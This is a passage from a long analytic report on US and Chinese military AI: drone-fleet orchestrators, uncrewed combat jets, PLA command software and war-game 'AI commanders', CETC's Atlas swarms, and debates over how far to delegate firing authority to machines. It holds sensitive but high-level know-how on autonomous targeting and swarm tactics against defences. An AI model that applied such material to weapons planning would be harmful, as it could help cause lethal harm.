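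Donovan called the human "the ethical decision maker" who must always understand what the system is doing and why. DIU did not specify in its announcement whether the operator must approve each attack. Plain-language orders can also be ambiguous. "Keep the strait clear" might mean warning boats off or sinking them, and a misunderstanding would affect the whole fleet. Showing the operator a plan to approve before anything moves would catch some of these errors.

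The Pentagon has published very little about what the software can do. In an update on 19 November 2026, it described the challenge as a test of whether companies' software could manage different kinds of vehicles, and promised to release the results at the end. The version carried by Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), includes no company names and no figures for vehicles, operators or errors. Evaluators tested the entries live and looked at whether they reduced operators' workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, but this does not show that any entry passed.

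Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were among the competitors, and that OpenAI was helping other entrants turn spoken orders into digital instructions.

The most detailed public demonstration is a video Scout AI (2026) released in February of its Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which the company says ran on real vehicles in California without a script or manual control. According to NextGen Defense, the video shows ground vehicles carrying drones to hidden positions, then the drones searching for a target, which one attacks while another watches and writes a report. The company filmed and edited the video, which covers one mission, so it can't show how often the system fails. Although the product's name is very similar to that of the Pentagon's orchestrator, the video doesn't establish that Scout AI is building the Pentagon's system.

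Even if the orchestrator works, its single operator may still need many support staff, as the operator in DARPA's 2021 swarm test did.

### Swarm Forge

Swarm Forge is a programme of competitions that Hegseth included in his January 2026 AI strategy, which also listed Agent Network. Combat units and technology companies are to work together to "discover, test and scale novel ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled capabilities", according to Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”*.

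The orchestrator challenge is supposed to produce software, and Swarm Forge tactics. For example, a unit might learn whether to send twenty drones together or in four waves, and an opposing unit might learn how to confuse them. This could be useful even if every drone were already on sale. Shephard describes the programme's purpose but reports no results.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force is developing larger drones, called collaborative combat aircraft, to fly alongside piloted fighters. These uncrewed jets could carry extra missiles, or fly ahead with sensors so that the pilot can stay farther from enemy defences. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, expected each to cost about $25 million to $30 million, roughly a third of the price of an F-35 fighter. They are much too expensive to throw away like small drones, but the Air Force could risk them more readily than a pilot.

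In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first prototypes. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A, also called Fury (unrelated to Scout AI's software of the same name), followed on 31 October, missing the Air Force's goal of a summer flight. Anduril said it took longer because it wanted the aircraft to fly itself from the start, with a person supervising instead of steering. The Wall Street Journal reported that a mechanical problem had damaged an engine during a ground test that summer.

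The aircraft need two kinds of software. Flight software keeps the jet stable and under control, while mission software determines how it carries out a task, such as searching an area or taking up a position beside a fighter. The Air Force bought the mission software separately from the aircraft, choosing Collins Aerospace for General Atomics' aircraft and Shield AI for Anduril's. It also set a common standard so that it could replace one company's software without rebuilding the jet. In February 2026, General Atomics' aircraft flew for more than four hours with Collins' software, carrying out commands that a person sent from the ground. Anduril reported that its aircraft had switched mid-flight from Shield AI's software to Anduril's.

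These flights are good evidence that the common standard works, but much weaker evidence about air combat, where an opponent is trying to deceive and destroy the aircraft. The Air Force and DARPA had tested something closer to combat in 2023, when software flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a piloted one. Safety pilots sat in the software-controlled jet, neither side fired weapons, and the Pentagon did not disclose who won.

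The Air Force has also flown Anduril's prototype with an inert missile attached. This kind of flight tests whether the jet can carry the missile safely, but not how the software handles a target or whether a person can stop a shot in time.

Congress has provided money for these aircraft, including $678 million in the 2025 reconciliation law. The Air Force has talked of eventually buying about 1,000 of them, with 100 to 150 in the first batch, but those are planning figures rather than totals of aircraft delivered to squadrons.

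Air Force leaders have said people will keep control over weapons. After riding in the software-flown F-16 in May 2024, Kendall told the Associated Press that there would always be human oversight when weapons are used. This could mean that a pilot must approve every shot ("in the loop"), or only that a pilot supervises and can intervene ("on the loop"). If the pilot must choose each target, the uncrewed jet is semi-autonomous.

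The pilot will also be flying another aircraft, perhaps while under attack. Suppose she approves a shot at one of two distant jets, and jamming cuts her link to the uncrewed aircraft ten seconds later. If the uncrewed aircraft then holds its fire, an enemy can protect its jets by jamming the link. If it fires on her earlier approval, it must confirm that it is still tracking the jet she chose, because she can no longer correct it.

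## What is known about China's command and decision software?

The PLA wants many of the same tools as the Pentagon, including software that fuses sensor data, marks possible targets and drafts plans. Much less public evidence exists about how well China's versions work. American staffs used Maven throughout the 2026 campaign against Iran, while China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Outsiders rely mostly on official speeches, the military's newspaper, academic papers and PLA notices inviting companies to bid for work.

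### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization in three stages. Mechanization brings in modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, informatization connects them through data networks, and intelligentization adds AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) says that the PLA is now working on informatization and intelligentization together, because AI needs the data that the networks collect.

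They link this work to system destruction warfare, a PLA theory of paralysing an enemy by attacking the sensors, communications and command posts that its forces depend on. Against a fleet, for example, the PLA might look for the one relay aircraft that lets the ships share radar data. PLA planners want AI to help find such weak points.

Xi Jinping, China's leader, set out the official goal on 30 July 2026 at a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. He called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further work on the "network information system" to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). The official summary doesn't define an "intelligent military system" or name any equipment, and the word "gradually" suggests a general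 direction with no deadline. In the same speech, Xi demanded the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces, saying that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command", as quoted in Reuters' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026).

The network information system is roughly China's counterpart to the American plan to connect every service's sensors and weapons. Defense One (2025) describes it as a way to combine data from operational units and create "dynamic kill networks". In such a network, any sensor could send target data to any suitable weapon, so losing one radar or launcher would not stop an attack.

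Norinco, a large Chinese arms company, makes the Intelligent Precision Strike System. Singer and Graham (2025), in *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle*, report that during an exercise the system sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield, tracked targets, devised strike plans, distributed firing information and carried out follow-up strikes. These functions cover most of the kill chain, but the list doesn't show whether an officer approved each strike, which would determine whether the product is a decision-support system or part of an autonomous weapon.

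Other announcements describe software with narrower uses. In March 2026, for example, an official military website said the navy was giving the frigate Qinzhou an algorithm to reveal blind spots during air defence. Analysts cited in Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) think China is choosing its military AI projects carefully and does not expect to match the United States soon.

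### Why PLA leaders want a machine's help

Few serving Chinese officers have combat experience. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that China uses AI as a substitute, through detailed war games, predictive models and campaign-planning software. The PLA is also trying to learn from people who have fought. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* (2026) cites a report in The Economist, based on anonymous sources, that PLA soldiers trained in drone and urban warfare at a Russian base near Volgograd.

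Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) give a second reason in *China's AI Arsenal*, an essay in Foreign Affairs. They argue that China's political and military leaders do not trust their own chain of command and fear that a fast war would overwhelm it. These leaders hope software can anticipate an enemy's moves and make up for what the essay calls a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

Xi has made the shortage of experienced commanders worse. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two senior commanders with substantial operational experience, according to Lim (2026) in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. The Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA, normally has seven members. By August it had only two, Xi and an officer who had spent his career investigating breaches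 of discipline.

The PLA's inexperience also makes the software harder to build. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, a summary of the Foreign Affairs essay, notes that the PLA lacks much of the data it needs to train military AI, such as recordings of the signals that different radars and weapons emit.

### What the PLA has asked companies to build

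*China's Military AI Wish List*, by three authors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most detailed public study of what the PLA wants. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The authors used keywords and an OpenAI language model to find these requests in a larger collection of procurement documents, and used the same model to translate them into English. They then read a large subset themselves and consulted the original Chinese for the requests they analysed.

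The "AI-related" total includes requests for virtual-reality equipment, data collection and factory robots as well as command software. It also includes early notices of planned purchases and later invitations to bid, so one project could account for more than one document. Probasco and colleagues didn't count the requests for each purpose, because many were too vague or covered several tasks.

| Purpose | Examples of what the PLA requested |
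|---|---|
| Following world events | Software that maps major events from news and other public sources, and predicts how certain kinds of event will develop |
| Directing forces | A "collaborative tactical cloud" for sharing data, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles (about 320 kilometres) |
| Targets at sea | Combined sensor data for tracking ships, recognition of submarines by their sound, and better homing for torpedoes |
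| Targets on land | Combined satellite and video images, and help for missiles in telling a target from its background |
| Targets in space | Calculation of a satellite's orbit and orientation, and detection of unusual changes in its path |
| Checking an attack | Estimates of structural damage from drone images |

Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking targets, the first three steps of the kill chain. The emphasis on the sea makes sense because China would have to find American ships and submarines before it could attack them. Some of the space requests may have nothing to do with attacks. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean an object that a sensor is trying to detect, and these requests were shorter and vaguer than the rest.

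American projects like Maven concentrate on planning and managing forces. The PLA also wants software that follows international news, predicts social unrest and works out the political views of foreign populations (first row of the table). Forecasts of unrest are harder to test than ship recognition. If a program predicts unrest in a city next month and nothing happens, its developers can't easily tell whether the program was wrong or the police prevented the unrest.

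These requests don't prove that the PLA has the capabilities it asked for. An office publishes a request before the work begins. A company must then win the contract, build the product, pass a test and persuade units to use it. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may have expected many of the projects to fail. For the 80-aircraft request, a company might deliver a working control station or only a simulation of the aircraft on a screen. The study doesn't show which requests led to usable products.

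Reuters had the same difficulty when it reviewed tenders, patents and research papers. It found a PLA tender from November 2024 for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but couldn't determine whether anyone had supplied them.

The study may also understate what China has. It covers only public documents, many of them addressed to companies that had never worked for the PLA, and it found no requests for major weapons. China's most advanced command software may well come from state arms companies under secret contracts. Other researchers can't easily check the quotations, because the requests are no longer online and the study doesn't identify individual documents, though its authors invite questions about them. The study is good evidence of what PLA offices wanted and were ready to pay for, but weak evidence of what Chinese commanders can use today.

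### The "digital chief of staff"

The best-known Chinese test of command software comes from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university. According to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026), Bo Huang led the research, which was published in the journal *Command Control and Simulation* on 12 March 2026. The software combines language models with battlefield data to help the commander of a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers.

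The software does part of the job of a chief of staff, who organises information so that the commander can decide. It filters incoming reports, points out the main dangers and lists what the commander still needs to know. Suppose a battalion has landed on a beach and its tanks are about to move inland. Forty reports have arrived about enemy fire, fuel and casualties, but none about the bridge the tanks have to cross. Like a good chief of staff, the software should detect the gap and send someone to look at the bridge, but the commander would still give the orders.

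The researchers tested it in a simulated beach landing with five military experts, who had an average of 12 years' service and experience in research on amphibious warfare. These experts may have been staff researchers or officers who had led a battalion. The main results were 43% faster decisions and accuracy above 90% under electronic jamming.

Published accounts disagree about what the 43% figure compares. CW Pakistan writes that the software let the command team act 43% faster than before. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* cites the South China Morning Post for the claim that the AI itself made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders. "43% faster" is also ambiguous. A decision that used to take 10 minutes might now take 5.7 minutes (43% less time) or 7 minutes (43% more decisions per hour).

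CW Pakistan describes the second number as accuracy in recalling vital data, and The Defense Post describes it as accuracy in identifying relevant information. It isn't the share of decisions that were correct. In a short Russian account, Alexander Ageev broadens it to general effectiveness under jamming. Recall is the easiest of the three for a computer, because jamming stops new reports from arriving but doesn't erase stored ones. The software could correctly recall that a bridge was intact an hour ago and still send tanks there after the bridge had been destroyed.

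Even 90% recall may not be enough. If a plan depends on 20 facts and the errors are independent, the software gets all 20 right only about 12% of the time.

Five people are too few to show how much the software would help other commanders. Neither CW Pakistan nor Ageev reports how many times the researchers ran the scenario, who judged the results or whether the faster decisions were better. If the same people worked first without the software and then with it, practice could also explain some of the improvement, as it could in the US Air Force's MASH experiment.

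It is also unclear whether any battalion uses the system. CW Pakistan's headline says China is deploying it, but the article says, more specifically, that the researchers built it into a command platform that can support a battalion. Ageev writes that the PLA is already introducing it at battalion level but does not identify a unit. The test is best treated as a laboratory result and the deployment as unconfirmed.

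The South China Morning Post reported on a paper by PLA researchers, saying they had tested a military AI on commercial language models made by the Chinese companies Baidu and iFlyTek. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* found no military AI in the original paper. The researchers had typed a question into the public chatbots and read the answer.

### The "AI commander" and DeepSeek

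PLA researchers have given software far more authority in a war game. At the Joint Operations College of the PLA's National Defence University in Shijiazhuang, a team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing built a "virtual commander" that imitates a human commander, including their experience, habits of thought and flaws. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* that it held supreme command in large simulated wars involving every branch of the PLA.

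Copying a commander's flaws makes sense in a war game because staff officers can learn more from a cautious or impulsive opponent than from one that always plays the best move. The researchers can also run many more games if they don't need a general to sit through each one. This does not show that the software could command real forces, and Chen writes that China forbids AI to do so. Only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA, and the researchers keep the virtual commander inside the laboratory.

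Other Chinese researchers build on existing language models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026) built a decision-making program for war games around DeepSeek-V3. A memory module keeps track of the game and fills in details that the user's questions leave out. If the user types "Can the second group still get there?", the program can add which group, which place and by when before the model answers. The program first makes an overall plan, then reviews the original tasks and updates them as time passes. Liu and colleagues report "good task planning capability", but only in war games.

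Researchers at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that also answers to the Central Military Commission, have built a system for similar purposes. In *Aiwu Large Model+*, Cui, Gao and colleagues say its advantages include understanding military terms and working with several types of input. They want to extend it to controlling crewed and uncrewed vehicles.

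The CSET study found PLA requests to deploy DeepSeek's models. These requests show that the armed forces themselves want the models, but not that they have used them in operations. A military office might want a language model to translate documents or draft reports, so a request is not evidence that the model chooses targets. The evidence that American staffs used Claude in the Iran war is stronger.

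NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* reports that PLA researchers appear to see AI-enabled battlefield command as the next step after uncrewed vehicles, but on a "distant" horizon. It adds that outsiders lack the access needed to measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces.

### Who may decide without asking?

In public, the PLA is firm that software will not replace commanders. Lim collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's newspaper. The number of articles that explicitly assigned the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number of articles about AI also grew, from 967 to 2,513, so the share of them that made this point rose more modestly, from about 4.7% to 6.1%.

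The usual argument in these articles is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Lim found operational language in them over 20 times as often as language about Party control. He searched for keywords instead of judging each article by hand, so his figures show how often certain phrases appear. Nothing appears in the newspaper without official approval, so the articles show the PLA's public position but not what its officers privately think.

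Some PLA writers complain instead that human commanders take too long because they have to ask permission. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) describes at least four such articles in the PLA Daily since 30 July, the day of Xi's Politburo speech. In October, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because troops had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. They proposed that a frontline unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow afterwards. In November, two researchers at the PLA's Air Force Research Institute cited Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, which lets troops hit a target without asking again if it is inside their assigned area and they received the authority beforehand.

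Shi and Zhao would still keep strategic and campaign-level operations under central command. Within a PLA unit, a Party committee oversees major decisions, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, an officer who represents the Party.

The two positions are compatible, because the delegation discussed in the articles would give authority to junior officers rather than to machines. Whether the Party would accept even that is disputed. American analysts doubt that it will let officers decide for themselves, according to DroneXL. Bresnick and colleagues worry that leaders who distrust their officers may rely on software instead. Lim doubts that this would work, partly because the PLA has spent years telling its officers that commanders are irreplaceable.

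The dispute depends partly on why approval is slow. Suppose a company finds a missile launcher that will drive away in six minutes, and its request to strike must pass through three headquarters in turn, each taking two and a half minutes. Approval would take seven and a half minutes, and the launcher would be gone. Software could send the same picture to all three headquarters at once, with a weapon already matched to the target, and they might agree in three minutes. The Party would get faster strikes without giving any junior officer more power. It might also gain control, since a distant general could watch a single company closely.

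This solution fails if the company loses contact with its headquarters. Besides slow approval, the PLA writers warned that long-range weapons can destroy large, fixed command posts and that dispersed units may receive no orders at all. The launcher then gets away unless an officer or a machine at the front already has authority to act. Headquarters would have to write the machine's rules beforehand. Party leaders who fear disloyalty might prefer the machine because it can't defect or develop ambitions, but it can also follow a bad rule exactly and repeatedly. Chen reports that the PLA is giving drones and robot dogs at the front more freedom to move and the power to fire, while people at headquarters keep command. If that is right, the PLA may delegate some firing decisions to machines before it trusts junior officers with much more freedom.

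Lim's strongest objection to relying on software is that its data may be false. Officers who have watched Xi remove their superiors have a reason to report that their units are ready when they aren't. Software that uses those reports will plan for forces the PLA doesn't have, perhaps sending a brigade with 60 working vehicles on a mission that needs 100. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", which suggests that the problem is real. PLA Daily writers often discuss poor training data and also discuss false reporting, but Lim found no article that connected the purges to the quality of the data military AI would use.

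The objection applies mainly to software that depends on what officers report, such as tools for planning a campaign or moving supplies. A program that looks for ships in satellite images doesn't use readiness reports, so the purges affect it much less. Many of the targeting requests in the CSET study were for software of this kind.

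## What can China's drone swarms do?

Chinese state television has shown trucks launching dozens of drones that fly together and hit targets at a test range. Almost all public information about these swarms comes from the state broadcaster, the companies that make them, or researchers with ties to the military. If the PLA starts letting machines at the front fire without human approval, drone swarms are a likely place to start.

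### Atlas

State broadcaster CCTV aired the first full demonstration of the Atlas system on 25 March 2026. Atlas consists of a launch truck called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. The truck carries the logo of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned company.

According to CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the script that accompanied the footage, each truck holds 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds. Emptying it would take about two minutes and 20 seconds. One operator can control up to 96 drones, or two truckloads. The drones can carry cameras or munitions, and Report.az's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026) also lists relay radios. The crew chooses the launch order and can, for example, send reconnaissance drones first, or jamming drones ahead of attack drones.

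For the demonstration, CETC's engineers had three similar-looking targets at a test range, one of them a command vehicle.

| Stage | What CCTV said the system did | What CCTV left open |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Carried out coordinated reconnaissance | How many drones took part, and who chose the area |
| Identification | Picked out the command vehicle by itself | Whether developers had trained the software on these same targets |
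| Launch | Opened the launcher and sent out drones | Who gave the order |
| Strike | Locked on to the target in flight and hit it | Whether a person approved the attack |

The footage shows an operator at work and screens displaying the range and the swarm. An engineer, Zhang Wei, announces that the swarm has "autonomously identified the command vehicle" and that "we will carry out an autonomous strike". He doesn't make clear whether the operator confirmed the target before the strike. If the operator did, Atlas would be semi-autonomous rather than autonomous under the US definition.

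One correct identification is also weak evidence of accuracy, because software that picked at random among three targets would be right a third of the time. A more useful test would repeat the search many times, sometimes with no command vehicle present, to see whether the drones attacked something anyway.

The operator can't be steering each of the 96 drones. Approving their attacks one by one, at five seconds each, would take eight minutes, which rules out individual approval if all the drones are to strike at once.

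Drones that strike together can overwhelm a defence. Suppose a gun can hit drones within 3 kilometres and destroys one every four seconds. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses that distance in 108 seconds. If 48 drones arrive together, the gun destroys 27 and the other 21 get through. If they arrive three seconds apart, as they left the truck, the gun has time to destroy them all. To attack together, the first drones therefore have to wait for the last, and CCTV says that nearly 100 can gather into a dense formation "within a short time". However, a weapon that affects a wide area could disable several drones in a dense formation at once.

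### Swarm 1 and the claim of 200 drones

Atlas grew out of Swarm 1, an earlier truck-mounted system. The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* dates the broadcaster's footage of Swarm 1 to 2024, though 3DTested reports that the PLA had already displayed it at the Zhuhai air show in 2021.

| | Swarm 1 | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Drones per truck | 48 | 48 |
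| Claimed drones per operator | More than 200 | Up to 96 |
| Trucks needed for that many | Five | Two |
| What state television showed | Researchers monitoring drones that could change roles | One attack from search to impact |

The figure of more than 200 comes from a January 2026 CCTV programme about a test by the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA university that also built the "digital chief of staff". Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) reports that each drone could switch between reconnaissance, distraction and attack, and that the researchers trained the swarm with simulators and real flights. Atlas's lower number is not necessarily a step backwards, because CCTV may have given a limit per command vehicle for Atlas and a limit per person for the university's test.

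CETC had already flown 119 drones together in June 2017 and 200 that November, according to Janes (2020). Those early swarms could do little more than keep their distance from one another. TWZ's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box* describes a September 2020 test in which a CETC subsidiary launched attack drones from tubes on a truck and from helicopters. A Chinese defence magazine predicted that the truck system would enter PLA service shortly afterwards. Public reports of the later tests don't show how many of these trucks PLA units have.

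DroneXL (2026) correctly wrote that American systems had not publicly matched the scale of the January test, but the gap is modest. In DARPA's 2021 swarm test, one operator directed 174 real vehicles. That operator needed a sizeable support team, and CCTV didn't say how many engineers and technicians supported the Chinese operator.

### What CETC says its swarms can't do yet

On 6 September 2026, CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute published an assessment of China's drone swarms. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarises it for a state-run newspaper. The institute warned against being too impressed by hundreds of drones flying together, and proposed judging a swarm on five capabilities instead.

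| Capability | What CETC says China has | What CETC says is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of one type of drone that recover by themselves from losses, broken links and interference | Mixed swarms that keep working where an enemy blocks communications |
| Situational awareness | Drones that combine their data to find, sort and locate targets, including camouflaged ones | Spotting small targets against a cluttered background |
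| Planning and decisions | Formation changes, route planning and sharing out tasks in large fixed-wing swarms | New tactics against an enemy that is also adapting |
| Carrying out missions | Rapid launch, reconnaissance, strikes and damage checks | Air, ground and sea vehicles working together, and operations with several services |
| Learning | Software that improves through trial and error, including practice against an opponent | Learning fully by itself during a mission |

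CETC sells these systems, so its claims of success need outside confirmation. Its admissions of weaknesses are more believable, because a seller rarely gains by understating a product. But CETC could still benefit from them, since the institute also recommends more research on mixed swarms, automatic coordination and resistance to jamming, and CETC could expect some of that work.

According to the table, uniform swarms already recover from interference, which seems to conflict with the recommendation for a breakthrough in jamming resistance. Both could be right if the drones cope with mild interference but fail under strong jamming, or if only mixed swarms need the breakthrough.

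The gap in planning may matter most in a war. Designers can prepare a swarm to change formation on command, but an enemy will create problems they did not foresee, perhaps by placing decoys or by letting the first wave pass and attacking the second. CETC says that China is still exploring how swarms should adapt to such problems.

Mixed swarms are harder to coordinate. An aircraft covers in a minute the distance a ground robot covers in half an hour, their sensors detect different things, and their makers may use different message formats. CETC calls for common standards to make the formats compatible, and the Pentagon hopes its orchestrator will solve the same problem for American drones. The institute also complains of duplicated work and too much hype in the Chinese industry, and asks for more realistic drills.

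Some evidence suggests that drone swarms can work in rough weather. CCTV reported in July 2026 that meteorologists had used them to observe Typhoon Noul throughout its landfall. But those drones did not face jamming or attempts to shoot them down.

### Jamming and defences

In a CCTV video, CETC's engineers said that "even with zero signal" the drones would still know how to finish the mission together and could operate "entirely on their own". Hosford (2026), in *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, thinks similar claims from China's civilian drone companies make CETC's claims somewhat more credible. They add only a little credibility, since those companies also have products to sell.

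"Zero signal" could mean the drones have lost contact with the operator, or with one another as well. Losing only the operator is easier to handle, because the drones can still exchange bids and warnings. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the defence university, told CCTV that its swarm cooperates through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation", which requires working links between the drones. He said his team had tested an algorithm under electromagnetic interference, and drones running it could still plan their paths and search an area. CCTV did not report how strong the interference was or how many drones completed the search.

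Justin Bradley, an engineer at North Carolina State University who studies autonomous systems, told The Wall Street Journal that drones' perception isn't yet good enough for them to locate each other. They depend on radio, which jamming easily disrupts. Onboard AI could help them track each other by camera, but developers struggle to find enough training data and to combine the AI with a drone's other controls. *Key Technologies for Loitering Munition Swarm Systems*, by Chinese specialists Zou, Chang and colleagues (2026), describes similar constraints, listing limited computing power and poor communications among the combat conditions that swarms of attack drones must cope with.

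There is even less evidence about defences. In January 2026 CCTV showed a navy unit practising against several attack drones that flew in waves low over the sea. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, find it most notable that the PLA now includes drone warfare in its annual training requirements. But the exercise tested the ship's defences, and state media didn't report how many drones would have got through. The arms company Norinco claims that its Hurricane 3000, a truck-mounted microwave weapon that disables electronics, works against small drones and swarms up to 3 kilometres away. The PLA evidently takes the threat seriously, and a similar American weapon could threaten Atlas too.

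There is no public record of the PLA using Atlas or Swarm 1 in combat, so outsiders have no measured success rate for either system against an enemy that jams, deceives and shoots.

### Hawks, doves and patents

The Wall Street Journal reviewed Chinese patents, research papers and tenders, and found that the PLA was intensely interested in swarms of drones and robot dogs. According to Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks*, a summary of the newspaper's report, Chinese defence companies, military institutes and military-linked universities have published at least 930 patent applications on swarm intelligence since the start of 2022. There were about 60 in the United States, and Chinese organisations filed at least ten of those.

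The number of patent applications shows where Chinese institutions are putting effort, but it's a poor measure of which country has the better swarm. Applicants don't need a working weapon, and they can file several applications for small variations of one idea. American companies may also prefer to keep military software secret. BGR's *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons* attributes all 60 American filings to US engineers, which makes the comparison between the two countries seem clearer than it is.

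Beihang University in Beijing received one of the patents in April 2024. Its engineers simulated a fight between two groups of five drones. The defenders copied how hawks choose prey and targeted the most vulnerable attacker, while the attackers followed rules based on doves. The defenders destroyed all five attackers in 5.3 seconds.

*Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (2023), a Beihang paper that appears to describe the same work, models each drone's movement in three directions and its rotation around three axes, so a simulated drone has to bank and turn like a real aircraft. Each defender makes its own decisions. The researchers calculated how long an interception would take, which determines the starting positions from which the defenders can win. In their comparisons, the defenders won more often and made more captures than defenders using other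 methods.

Bradley considered the work a minor advance but thought the realistic flight model showed a practical interest in making swarm combat work. The simulation shows that one set of rules beats another under conditions the researchers chose, including the enemy's behaviour. The paper models the attackers on how pigeons fly home, but a human opponent might instead send two drones as bait. A win at five against five also doesn't show that the method works with 96 drones sharing one crowded radio channel.

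In May 2026, researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University reported a swarm that kept hunting with its radios jammed and its cameras blinded, and destroyed 100% of its targets in simulation. DroneXL (2026) advises heavy scepticism about that figure. A perfect score mostly suggests that the test was too easy to reveal where the method fails. Even within the simulation, 30 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 10%.

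The systems requested in the tenders are further from being working weapons. One 2024 tender was for a vehicle-based "cognitive warfare" unit with reconnaissance drones, robot dogs, deepfake videos to project onto buildings, and a sound weapon almost loud enough to burst eardrums. Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the CSET procurement study, called it a "fever dream".

### Motherships and robot wolves

Small drones have short ranges. According to 3DTested, the Swarm-2's drones have a top speed of 100 kilometres an hour and can fly for more than an hour, so they could travel a little over 100 kilometres one way. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so drones launched from a truck on the mainland coast might not reach the other side. Janes suggested in 2020 that China could adapt the launcher for warships and landing ships.

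The Jiutian, a large uncrewed jet, is another way to bring small drones within range. Its maker, AVIC, also calls it Jetank. It has a 25-metre wingspan and a maximum take-off weight of 16 tonnes, and can carry 6 tonnes of cargo or weapons, according to Global Times (2024). The aircraft displayed at Zhuhai in 2024 had a section apparently designed to release smaller drones, though TWZ's *New Heavyweight Chinese Jet Drone Looks To Be A Swarm Mothership* (2024) noted that the aircraft might be a mock-up.

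Kadidal reports in *China's Jiutian drone swarm-launching UAV conducts first flight* that CCTV broadcast images of the Jiutian's first flight in December 2025. The flight does not show that the aircraft can release a swarm or that the drones can form up afterwards. The Jiutian would also be a large target, and an enemy who shot it down before it released its drones would destroy them all.

On land, the PLA paraded a pack of "robot wolves", which are armed, strengthened robot dogs, in September 2025. State television has also shown them in training. Their maker, China South Industries Group, says it is working on linking the packs with drones overhead. CETC lists this kind of mixed swarm as unfinished.

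A Chinese team set a record in 2026 with a swarm of 116 underwater drones. *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm* (Hively, 2026) treats the record as a geopolitical signal. Radio waves barely travel through seawater, so an underwater swarm can't simply reuse an aerial swarm's communications.

### Mass production

China's clearest advantage is in manufacturing. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that Chinese factories could make at least a million cheap, capable drones a year, while the United States was making tens of thousands at many times the price. That capacity is roughly 10 to 100 times American output.

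The comparison is rough because it sets what China could make against what the United States does make. It isn't a count of weapons in PLA warehouses. A factory that builds camera drones would need time to switch to folding-wing aircraft with target-recognition software, but both products need motors, batteries and skilled workers, and Hosford considers China far ahead of everyone else in batteries. If 1% of a million drones suited the Swarm-2, they would be enough to load about 208 trucks once.

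Some PLA writers want to build a way of fighting around these numbers. McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, describes a PLA Daily article of 17 March that relies on Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War. It puts a force's strength at

$$S = qN^2$$

where $N$ is the number of units and $q$ is the quality of each one. A force of 100 drones is four times as strong as a force of 50 equally good ones, so the smaller side would need drones four times as good to be equal.

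The law assumes that all the units can fight together. If jamming splits the 100 drones into two groups of 50 and the enemy fights them separately, their combined strength falls by half. The law also assumes that survivors keep shooting, but a drone that destroys itself when it attacks can't do that. Numbers help such drones mainly by overwhelming the defence. Against the gun in the earlier example, doubling a simultaneous attack from 48 drones to 96 would raise the number that get through from 21 to 69.

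## What do US, Chinese and international rules let machines decide?

Neither the United States nor China has a public rule that forbids a drone swarm from choosing its own targets. American policy requires tests and approvals before the military can field most such weapons. China says it would ban some autonomous weapons, but its definition is so narrow that it may not cover any existing weapon. The law of armed conflict applies to both countries, and its duties fall on people, whatever software they use.

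### Directive 3000.09

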